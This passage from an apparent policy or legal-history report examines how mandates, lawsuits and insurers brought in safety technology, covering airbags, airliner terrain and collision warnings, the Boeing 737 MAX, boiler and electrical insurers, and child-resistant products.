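The lawsuit's role in restoring the passive restraint rule has the strongest evidence of any link in the history of airbags. The Reagan administration had promised deregulation and had already withdrawn the rule. According to Mashaw's account to Roos, the ruling put the administration in a difficult position, because officials could not credibly claim that passive restraints did not work. Without the lawsuit, the rule would probably have stayed withdrawn for the rest of Reagan's presidency.

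Insurers had been promoting airbags for years. Allstate advertised them as early as 1975, and State Farm tracked how GM's airbag cars performed on the road. But their most effective step was going to court to save a mandate. This supports the idea that insurers influence regulators, though it is much weaker evidence for regulation by insurance.

### The Dole rule and the laws on wearing belts

Dole's 1984 rule required passive restraints in 10 percent of a manufacturer's 1987 cars, 25 percent of its 1988 cars, 40 percent of its 1989 cars and all of its 1990 cars. Manufacturers could use automatic belts instead of airbags, but a car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars during the first three years. Dole decided against allowing only airbags because they would add about $320 to the price of a car and she feared that the public would turn against them as it had against the interlock.

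The rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt-use laws by April 1989. This gave manufacturers a strong reason to want such laws, and executives from GM and Chrysler lobbied state legislators in person. One was Chrysler's Lee Iacocca, who had championed the interlock while at Ford. New York passed the first law, with a $50 fine, and officials there said 70 percent of people were wearing belts within a year.

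The lobbying won belt laws in many states but failed in its main purpose, which was to stop the passive-restraint rule. At least eight legislatures rejected belt laws, and many of the laws that passed fell short of Dole's conditions, for example because the fine was under $25. The rule for manufacturers therefore stayed in force, alongside the state laws for drivers that the threat of it had helped to produce.

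Laws requiring people to wear seat belts may have saved more lives than airbag requirements. Of the lives that NHTSA credited to its standards between 1983 and 2002, it attributed about 60 percent to seat belts and 4.6 percent to airbags, and it reported that the largest gains came with belt-use laws. Few cars had airbags for much of that period, so the comparison understates their effectiveness. Mashaw and Harfst also doubt NHTSA's method, which assumes that without its standards and other safety improvements, cars would still have had 1960 technology and nobody would have worn a belt. Still, New Hampshire, the only state without a belt law for adults in 2020, had belt use of about 70 percent, compared with more than 90 percent nationally.

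### Why manufacturers chose airbags

Automatic belts were cheaper than airbags and satisfied the Dole rule, so the rule alone can't explain why airbags prevailed. Mercedes-Benz had begun selling airbags as an option on some 1984 models and made them a focus of its advertising. In 1985 the General Services Administration, which buys cars for the federal government, ordered 5,000 Fords with driver's airbags under a $35 million contract. Ford then offered a driver's airbag to the public on its inexpensive Tempo for the 1987 model year. It sold 10,000 to 12,000 Tempos and similar Mercury Topazes with airbags, reportedly at a loss even when it charged $815 for the airbag alone.

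An order for 5,000 cars was too small to make airbags cheap. Abeles cites a study for NHTSA, which estimated that an airbag for the Tempo would cost the buyer $815 if Ford made 25,000 and $258 if it made 350,000. Manufacturers that offered airbags only as an option would sell few, which would keep the price high. A deadline covering all new cars could end that cycle by guaranteeing a large market.

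In 1988 Chrysler was the only American manufacturer fitting airbags as standard equipment. Albert Slechter, its director of federal government affairs, explained that an optional system made little sense when the Dole rule would soon require some passive restraint in every car. "They'll be standard equipment as we move toward 100 percent," he said. Chrysler also advertised its airbags heavily, so it evidently expected buyers to value them.

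The three big Detroit companies sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990, the first model year in which every car needed a passive restraint. Japanese manufacturers at first relied on automatic belts, and only 6 percent of the cars they sold in America in 1990 had airbags. By model year 1992 their share had reached 54 percent, slightly ahead of the American companies. Many buyers disliked automatic belts, and surveys showed a growing share of buyers ranking safety above price or fuel economy. Abeles thinks that buyers' interest in safety helped airbags spread and that airbags also made buyers more interested in safety.

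Congress did not require airbags specifically until December 1991, when the 1992 models were already on sale. The statute therefore can't have caused the Japanese companies' switch, and Abeles considers widespread adoption almost certain by then. The statute probably mattered more for passenger-side airbags and light trucks, where adoption was less advanced. The Dole rule forced manufacturers to choose a passive restraint, and buyers' dislike of automatic belts was a large part of why they chose driver's airbags.

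### Deaths caused by early airbags

Early airbags inflated with enough force to kill a child or a small adult sitting close to one, even in a minor crash. In 1984, Dole's department had noted the danger to people out of position, especially children in small cars. By April 2000, NHTSA had confirmed 158 deaths caused by airbags.

The crash test in Standard 208 was partly responsible for the danger airbags posed to some occupants. It measured how well a car protected an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and stopping that dummy in time took a powerful airbag. A manufacturer could pass the test with a design that endangered people who were smaller than the dummy or closer to the airbag. The first rule on child-resistant medicine bottles had a similar flaw.

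Reports of deaths from airbags had been appearing since the early 1990s. NHTSA attributed them to people not wearing seat belts until cases emerged of children who had been wearing them. According to the National Academies' *Expanding Airbags amid Public Outcry* (2026), the agency formally acknowledged in 1996 that airbags could kill children in the front seat. It ran a campaign to put children in the back seat, and parents of children who had died pushed it to adopt blunter warning labels than it had first proposed. It also let some owners install a switch to turn off the passenger airbag, but they had to apply first because the agency worried that adults would leave the airbag off.

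The lasting fix was a less forceful airbag, which NHTSA allowed from March 1997. Later airbags could also detect a small passenger and stay off. Deaths caused by airbags fell from about 0.8 a year per million registered vehicles in 1995 models to about 0.01 in 1999 models. Campaigning parents and the agency brought about most of this change. Manufacturers initially resisted a redesign, partly because they feared being sued if the new airbags did not always work.

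### What damages suits added

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver sued after a head-on collision pushed the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into his head. GM argued that it had no duty to design cars that protect people in a crash, an ability lawyers call crashworthiness. A federal appeals court disagreed, ruling that collisions are a foreseeable part of driving and that manufacturers must take reasonable care to limit the resulting injuries. Two years earlier, in *Evans v. General Motors*, another federal appeals court had sided with the company on the same question.

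*Larsen* was decided after Congress passed the 1966 Act and after the belt requirement took effect, so it cannot have caused either. But it opened the way for suits over missing safety features, including airbags. In the "no airbag" suits, most of which came after 1990, injured people argued that manufacturers had known for years that airbags saved lives but had left them out. Some of these cases settled.

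Part of the evidence that liability drove adoption is what officials believed. Dole predicted that competition, pride in their products and potential liability for deficient systems would keep manufacturers from simply choosing the cheapest restraint. Government lawyers later argued in *Geier v. American Honda* that manufacturers would probably have installed airbags in every car if they had known in 1984 that they could be liable for leaving them out.

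Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in the same case, rejected that argument. Airbags had been available for years before 1984, and during those years no federal rule gave manufacturers an arguable basis for claiming that it preempted such suits. Yet no manufacturer had put airbags in a substantial share of its cars. Stevens reasoned that Standard 208 would have been unnecessary if the risk of liability had been enough to make manufacturers install them.

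The timing of the court decisions supports Stevens. Federal appeals courts began ruling in 1988 that Standard 208 barred "no airbag" suits, just before airbag adoption began to rise quickly. Several state supreme courts later allowed such suits, but by then many new cars already had airbags. If liability had been the main cause, adoption should have been faster when the legal threat was greater.

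Liability may even have slowed adoption. Abeles reports that manufacturers worried about "no airbag" suits, but more about suits over airbags that failed to inflate, inflated for no reason or injured someone in a moderate crash. A company that fitted airbags early could face suits over a device few others had tried, while leaving them out was common practice.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question of preemption in *Geier* in 2000. Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord while wearing her seat belts, and claimed that the car's lack of an airbag was a design defect. The Court ruled against her by five votes to four. The majority held that the Dole rule deliberately gave manufacturers a choice of restraints and time to introduce them, and that a state-law duty to install airbags would interfere with both aims. A clause in the Act preserves liability for manufacturers that comply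 with federal standards, but the majority thought it did not protect suits that conflict with a standard's purpose.

The Court limited this reasoning in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). A passenger in a 1993 minivan died wearing a lap belt in a rear seat. Federal rules had allowed the manufacturer to install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat. The justices let the family's suit go ahead because giving manufacturers that choice had not been an important aim of the rule. A company can therefore sometimes be held liable for choosing the less safe of two options that federal rules allow.

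Neither decision can have done much to spread the safety feature at issue. Airbags had been mandatory in new cars for more than two years when the Court decided *Geier*, and a federal rule already required shoulder belts in rear center seats when it decided *Williamson*. The rulings matter more for later technologies, because companies can use them to judge whether following a flexible federal rule will protect them in court.

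### Courts, rules and recalls

Mashaw and Harfst argue that courts made it hard for NHTSA to require new safety features and easy for it to recall defective cars. Between 1968 and 1978 the agency lost six of the ten cases over its rules. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, but manufacturers had little reason to produce that evidence while they could challenge a rule before anyone had to comply with it. One industry executive reportedly said that tying the agency up in "so many little things" kept it from reaching the big ones.

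In recall cases, the same courts accepted that a part was defective if more than a trivial number had failed, even if the failures had caused no accidents. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. Yet a survey for Congress later attributed only 2.4 percent of accidents to vehicle failure. Recalls can fix faulty belts, but they are not a practical way to add airbags to cars designed without them.

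The authors see this as part of a legal culture that distrusts restrictions imposed before any harm but accepts penalties and compensation afterwards. During the same years, judges were making product liability suits easier to win. On this account, courts encouraged the legal tools that apply after harm and weakened rules imposed beforehand, which were the most likely to put a new safety feature in every car.

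Coglianese disputes the claim that NHTSA retreated from making rules. He found that it kept issuing many rules and that recalls did not increase after it lost in court or after it won recall cases. He accepts that its final rule documents fell from an average of 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules had little effect. About 98 percent of the measured cost that federal standards added to 2001 passenger cars came from standards in force by 1974 or from later upgrades to two of them. This evidence answers Coglianese's objection about the number of rules better than his objection about the timing of recalls.

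Besides the obstacles in court, Reagan's appointees at NHTSA blocked rules by repeatedly asking for more research. One engineer proposed a rule on child-resistant hooks for back seats that would have cost a dollar per car, and recalled that the agency's head kept sending it back with a request for a 97-cent hook. Nearly a third of the agency's professional staff left during these years. In Congress, John Dingell, a powerful Democrat whose district included Ford's headquarters, resisted attempts to revive car safety rules. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that too many forces worked against new rules for any single one to explain the decline.

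Their figures also raise doubts about how much the rules achieved. NHTSA identified 18 life-saving passenger-car technologies that its standards covered. Manufacturers had introduced all 18 before the relevant standard took effect, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars. Nine of those 14 came under the first set of standards, which Congress had meant to follow existing practice.

Some manufacturers may have been preparing for a rule, as they were with airbags. Most new cars already had driver's airbags when the 1991 statute took effect, but the Dole rule, announced in 1984, had been pushing manufacturers toward passive restraints since model year 1987.

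## Case history of warning systems in airliners

The federal airbag rules applied only to newly built vehicles, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can forbid airlines to fly any plane, old or new, that lacks a particular safety device. It has done so with two warning systems, one for planes about to hit the ground and one for planes about to hit each other.

### Ground proximity warning

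Pilots sometimes fly a working plane into a mountain or the sea because they do not know how low they are. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. After Scandinavian Airlines lost a plane this way in Turkey, the engineer Don Bateman worked with the airline in the 1960s on what became the ground proximity warning system. It measures height with radio waves and sounds an alarm if the plane is sinking too fast or the ground is rising toward it.

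In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami was busy with a landing-gear problem and did not notice that the autopilot had disconnected. The plane lost altitude and crashed in the Everglades, killing about 100 people. Airlines then began installing the new warning system voluntarily, according to *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025).

The FAA proposed the mandate for ground proximity warning systems on September 12, 1974, on the advice of accident investigators. Eleven weeks later, on December 1, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Many accounts trace the mandate to that crash, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'* calls it the impetus for a series of safety improvements, including this one. But the crash probably changed only the deadline. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*,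 the final rule of December 18, cited recent accidents as a reason to hurry and shortened the time for compliance. After December 1, 1975, no airline could fly a large jet or turboprop without the system. Some commenters had objected that existing instruments already gave crews enough warning. The FAA agreed that they did if crews were disciplined, but crews had continued to fly aircraft into the ground.

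The early system produced false alarms, and it measured only the plane's height above the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. Some crews also failed to respond. Near Pensacola in 1978, a Boeing 727 kept descending for nine seconds after the alarm began. The flight engineer then switched the alarm off, mistakenly thinking the captain had ordered it, and the plane hit the water.

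In December 1995 an American Airlines jet with a working ground proximity warning system hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia. The alarm came too late, and 159 people died. Bateman's team had by then developed an enhanced version that compares the plane's position with a stored map of the terrain. The investigators asked the FAA to evaluate it and, if it worked, to require it. Government researchers found that it could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of the 1985–1995 terrain crashes they studied. The FAA's 2000 rule, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System*, required it by March 2005.

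Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, reported that no American plane with the enhanced system had ever had a terrain crash. Potter worked for the FAA and was writing only a year after the deadline. That record ended in 2013, when a UPS cargo plane with the system hit the ground short of a runway in Alabama, killing both pilots. Still, Young cites an Airbus analysis in which the rate of terrain crashes fell by a factor of seven between 1997 and 2017. Part of that decline was due to better navigation displays, which were introduced in the same years.

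In a study of 156 crashes into terrain from 1988 to 1994, three-quarters of the planes had no ground proximity warning system. Planes without the system probably made a minority of flights, since rules already required it on most large airliners, so the study suggests a large benefit. The comparison is rough because the planes without it were often smaller and used airports with fewer navigation aids, which would have made them more likely to crash anyway.

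### Collision avoidance

Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and engineers spent the next three decades on a device to prevent such accidents. Many early designs worked only if both aircraft carried the new equipment, so the first airline to buy it would have gained little. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) reduced this problem by using transponders, radio units that many aircraft already carried so that controllers could identify them. TCAS sends a signal, and the transponders' replies show the distance to other aircraft and usually their altitude.

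The collision avoidance system TCAS gives two levels of warning, as Wagner (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. A traffic advisory tells pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend, which they are trained to do at once. If both aircraft have the full version, TCAS II, the two units coordinate so that they don't tell both planes to climb or both to descend.

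In 1978 an airliner and a small Cessna collided over San Diego, killing 144 people. The FAA chose a collision avoidance system called TCAS in 1981. Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype soon afterward, and United and Northwest later tested near-production units, but these trials involved only a few planes. In August 1986 another airliner hit a small plane over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, and 82 people died. The investigators urged the FAA to speed up its work on TCAS. In December 1987 Congress required TCAS II on airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991. It later allowed the FAA to extend the deadline to the end of 1993.

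| Device | Prominent crash | Rule or statute | Deadline | Crash to deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity warning | Everglades, 1972 | FAA rule, 1974 | December 1975 | 3 years |
| Enhanced terrain warning | Cali, 1995 | FAA rule, 2000 | March 2005 | 9 years |
| TCAS II | Cerritos, 1986 | Statute, 1987 | December 1993 | 7 years |

It took 15 years after the San Diego collision, and 37 after the Grand Canyon collision, to equip airliners with TCAS. For most of that time no manufacturer had a certified unit to sell, so the delay was not simply a matter of airlines refusing to buy it.

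The mandate was based on the number of passenger seats, so it left out cargo planes. Pilots at UPS petitioned the FAA to cover them, and Congress included them in 2000.

Between the 1993 deadline and 2025, no midair collision killed anyone aboard a large American airliner. TCAS may account for only part of this record, because such collisions were already rare and the FAA had also begun requiring altitude-reporting transponders near major airports. TCAS also depends on pilots following its instructions. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a Russian crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. They hit a cargo plane whose crew had followed TCAS, and 71 people died.

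### How investigators turn crashes into rules

The FAA must certify a new airliner's design before the manufacturer can deliver it, and must also approve equipment that an airline adds later. Certification relies on engineers anticipating failures, and aviation has unusually good ways of discovering the ones they miss.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) establishes the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it can't make rules. In February 1975, the NTSB (1975) welcomed the new ground-warning rule and asked the FAA to add an alarm for planes that drop below the correct path to the runway, because more than half of major airline accidents in the previous five years had happened during the approach. The FAA was free to refuse. Investigators can therefore recommend expensive changes and criticize the regulator without having to defend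 a rule's cost, but good recommendations can also go unadopted for years.

Flight recorders preserve instrument readings and cockpit sound, so investigators rarely have to guess what a crew did. In January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington. A controller had told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, but the helicopter's voice recorder showed that they never heard those words, because someone aboard had blocked them by pressing a microphone button for 0.8 seconds (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

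Incident reports can reveal a danger before anyone dies. Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA. The FAA started a national reporting program about five months after the crash. NASA soon took over handling the reports, because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

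These methods also help people who sue. A federal statute keeps the NTSB's conclusions about cause out of damages suits, but lawyers can use the factual evidence its investigators collect. Few plaintiffs injured by other products have comparable evidence.

### Airline liability and insurance

In theory, airlines have strong financial reasons to avoid crashes. A crash kills many people, the airline is easy to identify, and each family has a claim large enough to interest a lawyer. Treaties long capped what airlines owed on international flights. The 1999 Montreal Convention made airlines strictly liable up to a fixed sum per passenger, and liable beyond that sum unless they could show they were not at fault. A 1994 statute barred most suits against makers of older small planes, but it does not protect makers of airliners.

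Insurers have power over airlines too, because airlines generally cannot fly without cover. After the September 11 attacks, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they would withdraw most cover for damage on the ground from war or terrorism, and governments had to step in to keep planes flying. It is harder for insurers to use that power to promote a particular device, because airliner crashes, like chemical plant accidents, are too rare for an insurer to work out from its claims how much one alarm should change the premium.

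Aviation also offers a test of whether liability and insurance did less than mandates, because the ground-warning rules at first left out many aircraft. Small commuter turboprops were exempt until the 1990s because the FAA thought their pilots could recover more quickly from an unnoticed descent. Business jets flown by their owners were exempt until the 2000 rule. Throughout these periods, the operators of these planes faced lawsuits and had reason to insure. Yet studies found that ground proximity warning could have prevented many of the turboprop crashes. Business jets without it crashed in 1991 and in 1994, when 12 people died near Washington. In its 2000 rule, the FAA reported that the enhanced system could have prevented 95 percent of the 44 crashes into terrain that its researchers had studied among privately operated planes. The National Business Aviation Association still wanted these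 planes exempted, so that companies could decide how to equip them.

This is fairly good evidence that lawsuits and premiums did not get the device into every plane where it would have saved lives. The comparison is imperfect because the equipment costs more per passenger on a small plane, and a crash kills fewer people, so the expected damages are lower. The crash figures also leave out any exempt operators who bought the device and landed safely.

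Large airlines acted before some rules required them to. Aviation Week's *AIRLINES TO INSTALL EGPWS BEFORE MANDATE* reported that American carriers would voluntarily put the enhanced ground proximity warning system on most of their planes. British Airways committed £20 million to new cockpit displays with the system, according to Breaking Travel News. Fear of lawsuits may have been one motive, alongside reputation and the value of the planes. The airlines could also expect a mandate, because the NTSB had already asked for one and Vice President Al Gore wanted the system on every commercial aircraft flying over the United States. Mandates mattered more for operators that did not install the system voluntarily. For the large airlines, the evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

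### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification with a fatal flaw in software called MCAS. Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles. The software pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high, but it relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

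The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during flight testing. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond within seconds.

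Boeing intended every 737 MAX to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on planes whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

Investigators had data from the Lion Air flight recorder within weeks. An FAA analysis then estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, and the FAA grounded the plane only after most other countries had. The cause was traceable and the FAA had the power to act, but it misjudged how quickly it needed to do so.

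Boeing settled most of the families' suits confidentially. In the Ethiopian Airlines cases it accepted liability in 2021, and the families gave up their claims to punitive damages, so no jury had to decide what its managers had known. In November 2025, the jury in the first damages trial to reach a verdict awarded one victim's family about $28 million. Shareholders who sued the directors won more visible changes. Under a $237.5 million settlement, which the directors' insurers paid, Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience and create an ombudsman for employees' concerns.

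The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS. In a 2021 agreement to postpone prosecution, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the crash victims' families. Prosecutors tried one employee, a former test pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Prosecutors later found that Boeing had broken the agreement, but a judge rejected the guilty plea they negotiated with the company. In 2025 the two sides reached another agreement, worth about $1.1 billion and including money for safety programs, and the judge dismissed the case.

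The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States, and in January 2020 Boeing put the total cost at more than $18 billion. The FAA would not let the plane fly again until MCAS compared both sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. The grounding forced Boeing to repair a flaw that neither the mandate system nor the threat of lawsuits, which was present throughout the plane's design, had prevented.

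In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who certify on its behalf, and managers who pressure them face penalties. The FAA must also reconsider its assumptions about how fast pilots react. After a two-year grace period, the Act would have barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts. Two versions of the MAX missed that deadline. Congress exempted them in 2022, but in return required extra safeguards against faulty sensor readings across the MAX fleet.

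### The 2025 collision near Washington

The collision of January 29, 2025, killed all 67 people aboard the Army helicopter and the airliner, a regional jet that PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines. The jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, worked as designed. It gave the pilots a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. TCAS II does not issue instructions to climb or descend when a landing plane is below 900 feet, because its designers wanted to limit false alarms near the ground.

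The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) put much of the blame on the FAA. The agency had placed a helicopter route beneath the path of landing airliners and had not acted on incident reporting data that showed repeated close encounters there. The FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating safety, so the regulator had helped create the hazard. In December 2025 the federal government admitted liability in a suit by a victim's family. Any damages will probably have less effect on the agencies responsible because taxpayers will pay them.

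Another safeguard, ADS-B In, was already available. This equipment receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and can show pilots nearby traffic. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to send these broadcasts at least once a second, a function called ADS-B Out, but it has not required ADS-B In. The regional jet had only ADS-B Out. American had voluntarily fitted ADS-B In to many of its own Airbus jets, so some airlines will adopt such equipment without a mandate, but not necessarily on every plane that carries their passengers.

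The NTSB found that a system using ADS-B In could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. But the gain depends on the equipment. In a simulation Wagner describes, the newest collision avoidance system, which also uses ADS-B broadcasts, gave its advisory only 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II had. Lowering the cutoff for climb and descent orders to 300 feet reduced the simulated risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent.

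The NTSB had repeatedly recommended ADS-B In before the collision. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require it, and in April 2026 the House passed its own safety bill, the ALERT Act. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that negotiators agreed in November on the requirement for civil aircraft but had not yet agreed on the rules for the military.

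Congressional negotiators announced a full agreement on the ROTOR Act on December 7, 2026. According to Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026), aircraft that must already broadcast their position would need ADS-B In by the end of 2031, and larger aircraft would need it built into the cockpit. Military aircraft would have to broadcast their position on routine and training missions in civilian airspace. Congress had not yet voted on the final text, and its leaders planned to include it in a year-end package. If the bill becomes law, the ADS-B In deadline will fall almost seven years after the collision, about as long as TCAS took after Cerritos.

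## Case histories of boilers, electrical goods and household products

The case that insurers made products safer is strongest for steam boilers and electrical goods, where they paid engineers to look for defects before an accident. Insurers had little to do with making refrigerators, medicine bottles, lighters or table saws safer, so those products show how lawsuits and legislation work without insurance.

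### Boilers and Hartford Steam Boiler

A boiler can explode because of a crack, a corroded plate or a jammed safety valve. In the 1850s a boiler exploded in the United States almost once every four days, according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, and many people dismissed the explosions as acts of God. HSB, originally called the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, was founded in Connecticut in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the Mississippi steamer Sultana killed more than 1,800 people.

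An association in Manchester, England, was already inspecting its members' boilers but did not pay if one exploded. In 1859 another British company added insurance to the inspections, as the actuarial paper *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* recounts. Hartford's founders brought the combination to America. HSB describes the insurance as an incentive to have the boiler inspected and a guarantee that the inspection was good. If an inspector missed a dangerous crack, the company had to pay for any resulting explosion.

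In January 1871, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of which they considered dangerous. Hartford could learn from hundreds of defects a month in boilers that had not exploded, while an insurer of chemical plants had to wait for accidents. It also had a direct interest in repairs. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported in 1869 that one of the company's 2,500 boilers had been slightly damaged that month, and that Hartford paid to mend it.

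The inspections probably prevented explosions, but it is hard to tell how many. Around 1900 the United States had several hundred boiler explosions a year, more than in the 1850s, because factories were using far more boilers. A lower explosion rate among insured boilers would not show how many explosions the inspections prevented either, since careful owners may have been more likely to buy a policy and Hartford could refuse to cover the worst boilers.

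Congress imposed safety rules on steamboats long before the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler existed. An 1838 Act required regular boiler inspections and made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but it did not specify what test inspectors should use, and boilers kept exploding. An 1852 Act required pressure tests and licensed engineers, and deaths from steamboat explosions fell over the next few years. It did not prevent the disaster on the Sultana, which had a hastily patched boiler and was carrying several times its permitted number of passengers. The steamboat laws also did not cover factory boilers, which became Hartford's main business.

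HSB's *The Company* claims that the insurer's own "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. The standards may well have been influential, but they could bind only owners who wanted a policy. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state responded with compulsory rules for boiler construction, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code that many states and cities adopted. Explosions later became rare, although better steel and the switch from steam engines to electric motors in factories also helped. Many state laws let an insurer's engineer carry out the required inspection. Insurers supplied much of the expertise, and the laws applied it to owners who would not have bought insurance.

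### Electrical goods and Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers could not send an engineer to check every lamp and switch, so they paid for a laboratory to test the designs. William Henry Merrill, a young engineer, had inspected the many new electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The fair ran without a major electrical fire (UL Research Institutes, *Our History*). Merrill then opened a small laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report on March 24, 1894 (Brady, *129 Years*). The Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association provided the money, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), "underwriter" being another word for insurer.

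Insurers shared the cost, so none of them had to pay alone for research that its competitors could copy. Manufacturers submitted products to UL, and those that passed could eventually carry its label. The law did not at first require the label, but insurers and local building inspectors favored approved equipment. Insurers had also helped write a national electrical code in 1897, which many cities made law. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reproduces a 1914 address in which Merrill described a new and enlarged plant to fire-protection specialists.

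It is even harder to estimate how many fires UL prevented than how many explosions Hartford prevented. One fair without a serious electrical fire is weak evidence, and later fire totals could have risen even as each appliance became safer, because people were buying many more of them.

Insurers had three advantages with boilers and wiring. Losses were frequent enough to learn from. An engineer could usually see the cause, such as a thin plate or an overheated wire, before it led to a failure. Insurers also paid for the damage directly, so they lost money when an insured factory burned down whether or not anyone sued or could prove fault, whereas a liability insurer pays only when a victim's claim succeeds.

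### Refrigerators, medicine bottles and lighters

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972, and the agency took over enforcing the existing laws on refrigerators and medicine packaging. It can seek recalls and set mandatory standards for most household products, but it must rely on an industry's voluntary standard if this would reduce the risk adequately and most manufacturers comply with it.

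| Product | Safer design feasible by | Who pressed for it | Standard in new products | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators that open from inside | Mid-1950s | Press and public, after children suffocated | October 1958 | Deaths fell, but the Act's share is unclear |
| Child-resistant medicine packaging | 1967 | Doctors | From 1972, in stages | Child deaths from medicines down by up to 45% |
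| Child-resistant lighters | About 1990 | A nurse, and families who sued | July 1994 | Fires started by under-fives down 58% relative to older children |
| Table saws that stop on contact with skin | 1999 | The inventor, injured users and a consumer group | Not standard | No significant change in injuries, 2010–2021 |

Old refrigerators had latches that opened only from the outside, and children who climbed into discarded ones suffocated. People buying a new refrigerator had little reason to think about what might happen after they threw it away. When a child died, the family could more easily blame whoever had abandoned the refrigerator than the company that had made it many years earlier. Newspaper reports of the deaths helped persuade Congress to pass the Refrigerator Safety Act in 1956. Government researchers then put 201 children aged two to five in a mock refrigerator to see how they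 would try to escape. The resulting standard required the door to open with a 15-pound push from inside, and manufacturers largely met it by replacing latches with magnetic seals. Deaths fell only gradually, because old refrigerators lasted for decades. Laws requiring owners to remove the doors before discarding refrigerators also helped, so the Act's effect is hard to isolate.

The safer design for medicine bottles came from the safety campaign itself. Henri Breault, a Canadian pediatrician, pressed for a cap that children could not open, and in 1967 an inventor patented the Palm N' Turn, which opens only if pushed down while turning. Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970. As *Chasing red herrings* explains, the Act requires packaging to be significantly difficult for children under five to open, but the packaging does not have to keep every child from opening it. Regulators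 applied the Act to aspirin in 1972 and to most prescription drugs in 1974.

CPSC staff credit the Act and its regulations with saving more than 900 children. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a 2026 review, cites a reduction of nearly 45 percent in fatal medicine poisonings among children under five. Some economists have argued that the caps made parents careless about where they left medicines. If so, the figures already include the resulting deaths, and the caps still saved lives overall. The review also notes that more than half of child poisonings still involve products in compliant packaging. This is weaker evidence against the caps than it may seem, because once nearly all medicines have them, most of the remaining poisonings will involve capped medicines.

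Lighters provide better evidence that a mandate worked. In the early 1990s, children under five playing with lighters started more than 5,000 home fires a year, which killed about 150 people annually, according to the CPSC. A Kentucky nurse had petitioned the agency for a rule in 1985. Families were also suing manufacturers, and courts disagreed about whether a product made for adults had to be child-resistant. In *Griggs v. BIC* (1992), a federal appeals court let one family's negligence claim go ahead. The threat of more suits may have made manufacturers more willing to accept a rule. Child-resistant prototypes existed by 1990, when researchers tried them in 200 homes and found that 38 percent of the children could work an ordinary lighter after a demonstration.

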